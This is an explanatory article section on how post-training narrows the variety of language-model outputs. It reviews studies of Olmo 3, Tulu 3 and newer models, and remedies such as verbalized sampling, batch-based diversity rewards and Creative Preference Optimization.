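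Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, which makes it possible to separate the two. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used embeddings to measure how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks. Zhang and colleagues made a similar measurement on poems by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The table shows how much of the base model's variety was left after each stage:

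| Model | After imitating examples | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Tulu 3, poems | 46% | 24% | not given |

In all three cases, the largest loss came during the imitation stage, before any preference data was used. DPO then removed over a third of what remained in Instruct and about half in Tulu, but little in Think, which had little left by then. Think's training examples came from just two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix. Both sets included output from models trained with reinforcement learning, so the imitation stage may pass on some narrowing that began in those models.

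The finished models' stories were much less varied than the base model's. Sixteen attempts by the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for either finished model. Yet an LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Think's stories became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning, so a developer who counted repeated phrases would have concluded that variety had improved.

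Some of the lost variety wasn't worth keeping, because a base model often wanders off the task and its different failures count as variety. Stories can't be checked for correctness, but on tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers. About 83% of the loss in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a programming test.

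Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the favourite answers are already present in the base model and that later training only brings them out. After they trained a base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on other topics, it had favourite images for most of the topics they tested. Adding one example that used a topic's favourite image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model still chose a river 48% of the time. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven copies were added.

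Zhang and colleagues derive the same sharpening from judges' preference for the familiar, but here it occurred without judges. Such a bias may add to the narrowing, but it can't be the whole explanation.

The stages in the table also leave out reinforcement learning against a reward model, since the final stage of both Olmo models used verifiable rewards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They used GRPO to train a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on a reward model's scores. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, the average number of distinct answers per request fell from 5.28 to 2.08. For a model with 70 billion parameters, which had less variety at the start, it fell from 2.95 to 2.31. So preference training does reduce variety, and the size of the reduction depends heavily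 on how much variety earlier stages have left.

### Newer models

Parikh's census, which includes models released up to October 2026, scores each model by how rare its answers are among the other models' answers. The score is in bits, and one extra bit means answers half as common. OpenAI's models became more conventional, falling from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini, Grok and Qwen moved the same way. Anthropic's models did too, down to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest score of all. Several later ones reversed direction, with Claude Fable 5 at 1.76 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, although Claude Fable 5.1 fell back to 1.30. When Parikh separated large models from small ones, no clear overall trend remained across the companies.

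*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which compares the range of topics that models bring up, also reports some evidence that variety is recovering. Leading newer models were more varied than the larger models of the previous generation, but no more varied than smaller models. Base models were the most varied.

A model's answers can differ from other models' and still be the same for every user. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, though cheddar and apple are more common answers.

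Reasoning before answering seems to make the choice more conventional. Among the 25 models in Parikh's study that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits with the usual settings and 2.10 without reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues, however, found that preventing Olmo 3 Think from reasoning didn't restore variety, apart from a small increase on stories. The two results are compatible because Parikh compares a model's answers with other models' answers, while Karouzos and colleagues compare a model's answers with one another. Karouzos and colleagues also made the model skip reasoning when it had always reasoned in training.

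### Asking for several answers

The simplest remedies change only the prompt, but telling a model to be original has a limited effect. In Parikh's study of 44 models, requests for an unusual fruit produced durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

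Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, prompts a model for five responses and the probability of each. They reason that a model with collapsed variety gives the most typical reply to any prompt, so it answers "tell me a joke" with one particular joke but answers a request for a distribution of jokes with a spread of them. The method increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On Tulu's poems, it kept about 67% of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 24% for an ordinary prompt. It takes more computation, and it sometimes made smaller models' writing worse.

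People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Asked for one | Asked for five | Asked for five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the benefit came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities as well mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage in asking for probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. GPT-4o, allowed up to 50 answers, covered 90% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 84% when asked for probabilities too.

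*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, even though they could state the right probabilities. This is a reason to let the model describe the options and have a program pick one.

Verbalized sampling aims to recover the variety of the base model, which learned it from existing text. It can therefore bring back images and plots that preference training had suppressed, but there's no reason to expect them to be new to literature. Users can increase variety further by asking for responses with a probability below some limit. This comes closer to originality, but it relies on the model's own estimate of what is unlikely. If the model gives everyone much the same list of five stories, 1,000 readers will have only about five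 different stories among them, instead of one.

### Rewarding difference within a batch

A developer can instead include variety in the reward by comparing each output with others. Li and colleagues have the policy write eight responses to a prompt. A classifier trained on human labels identifies which responses say essentially the same thing, and each response's difference score is the share of the other seven that don't match it. The reward is the reward model's score multiplied by this difference score.

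Suppose a response scores 0.9 but shares its idea with five of the other seven. Its difference score is 2/7, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/7, or about 0.26. A response that scores 0.7 and shares its idea with none of the others keeps the full 0.7. A response's reward therefore falls as its idea becomes more common in the policy's output, which can't happen when each text is scored on its own.

The reward model's zero point is otherwise arbitrary, but it matters when scores are multiplied. If a repeated response scores −2, multiplying by 2/7 raises its reward to −0.57, which encourages repetition. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a variant that avoids this problem by first passing the score through a logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

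The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way gave 5.49 distinct answers per request, slightly more than before training and far more than the 2.08 from ordinary GRPO. Its creative writing also improved, reaching 905 on a benchmark that uses chess-style ratings, compared with 659 for ordinary GRPO and 636 before training. The researchers think variety helps the policy explore and find better responses to reinforce. However, language models judged the quality, and the classifier that counted distinct answers had learned from the same human labels as the one in the reward, so the count may overstate the method's benefit.

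Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, add the two parts together. An LLM judge compares pairs of responses in both orders, and the winner gains reward while the loser loses it. Each response also earns a bonus for the distance between its embedding and the average embedding of a small group. They tested this on role-playing, where a chatbot speaks as a given character, and counted clusters of similar responses:

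| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | With the group bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

The bonus recovered some variety but left every model well below its starting point. It also lowered the largest model's score for general response quality from 2.81 to 2.60. When the researchers kept the bonus but replaced the pairwise judgements with separate scores, the number of clusters jumped to 7.67 and the model got much worse at staying in character. Kim and Runco rejected adding originality to usefulness because addition lets a response make up for poor quality by being odd.

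Rewards based on embeddings can also encourage differences that readers wouldn't care about. A policy can exploit general measures of wording and meaning, so *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) argues for rewarding variety in genre, style, tone and names instead.

All these rewards compare a response only with others that the same policy wrote for the same prompt in the same batch. A policy can earn the full reward for diversity by using a different well-worn plot in each of eight responses, then use the same eight plots in the next batch. This solves the repetition problem for a user who wants eight suggestions, but an old plot still counts as new if no other response in the batch uses it.

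### Comparing with human answers

*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) does use human work as the comparison. The team gathered more than 200,000 human responses from tests of creativity, each rated by at least two judges. They turned part of these into 42,058 preference pairs and trained models on them with DPO, giving some pairs more weight than others. A pair gets more weight if its preferred response differs in meaning from other people's preferred responses to the same prompt, or if a language model gives the words in that response a low probability. The weight can also include a measure of novelty and a reward model's score for quality. A pair with a weight of 0.9 affects training three times as much as one with a weight of 0.3.

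The resulting models scored higher than ordinary DPO on automatic measures of novelty, variety and surprise. In 320 blind comparisons on a sentence-completion task, people found the version without the quality score more creative than every baseline, including GPT-4o. Adding the quality score reduced this advantage. The researchers also noticed more unsafe or toxic responses, even to harmless prompts.

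This is closer to originality than variety within a batch is, because the training favours answers that few other people gave. But only the human responses in the training data are compared this way. Nothing checks whether the policy's own answers are new, so it may learn one unusual answer and repeat it. Each human response is also compared with only a small set of other answers to the same test question. An idea that is rare in that set may be common in published fiction, and the people who judged the sentence completions had no way to tell whether it was.
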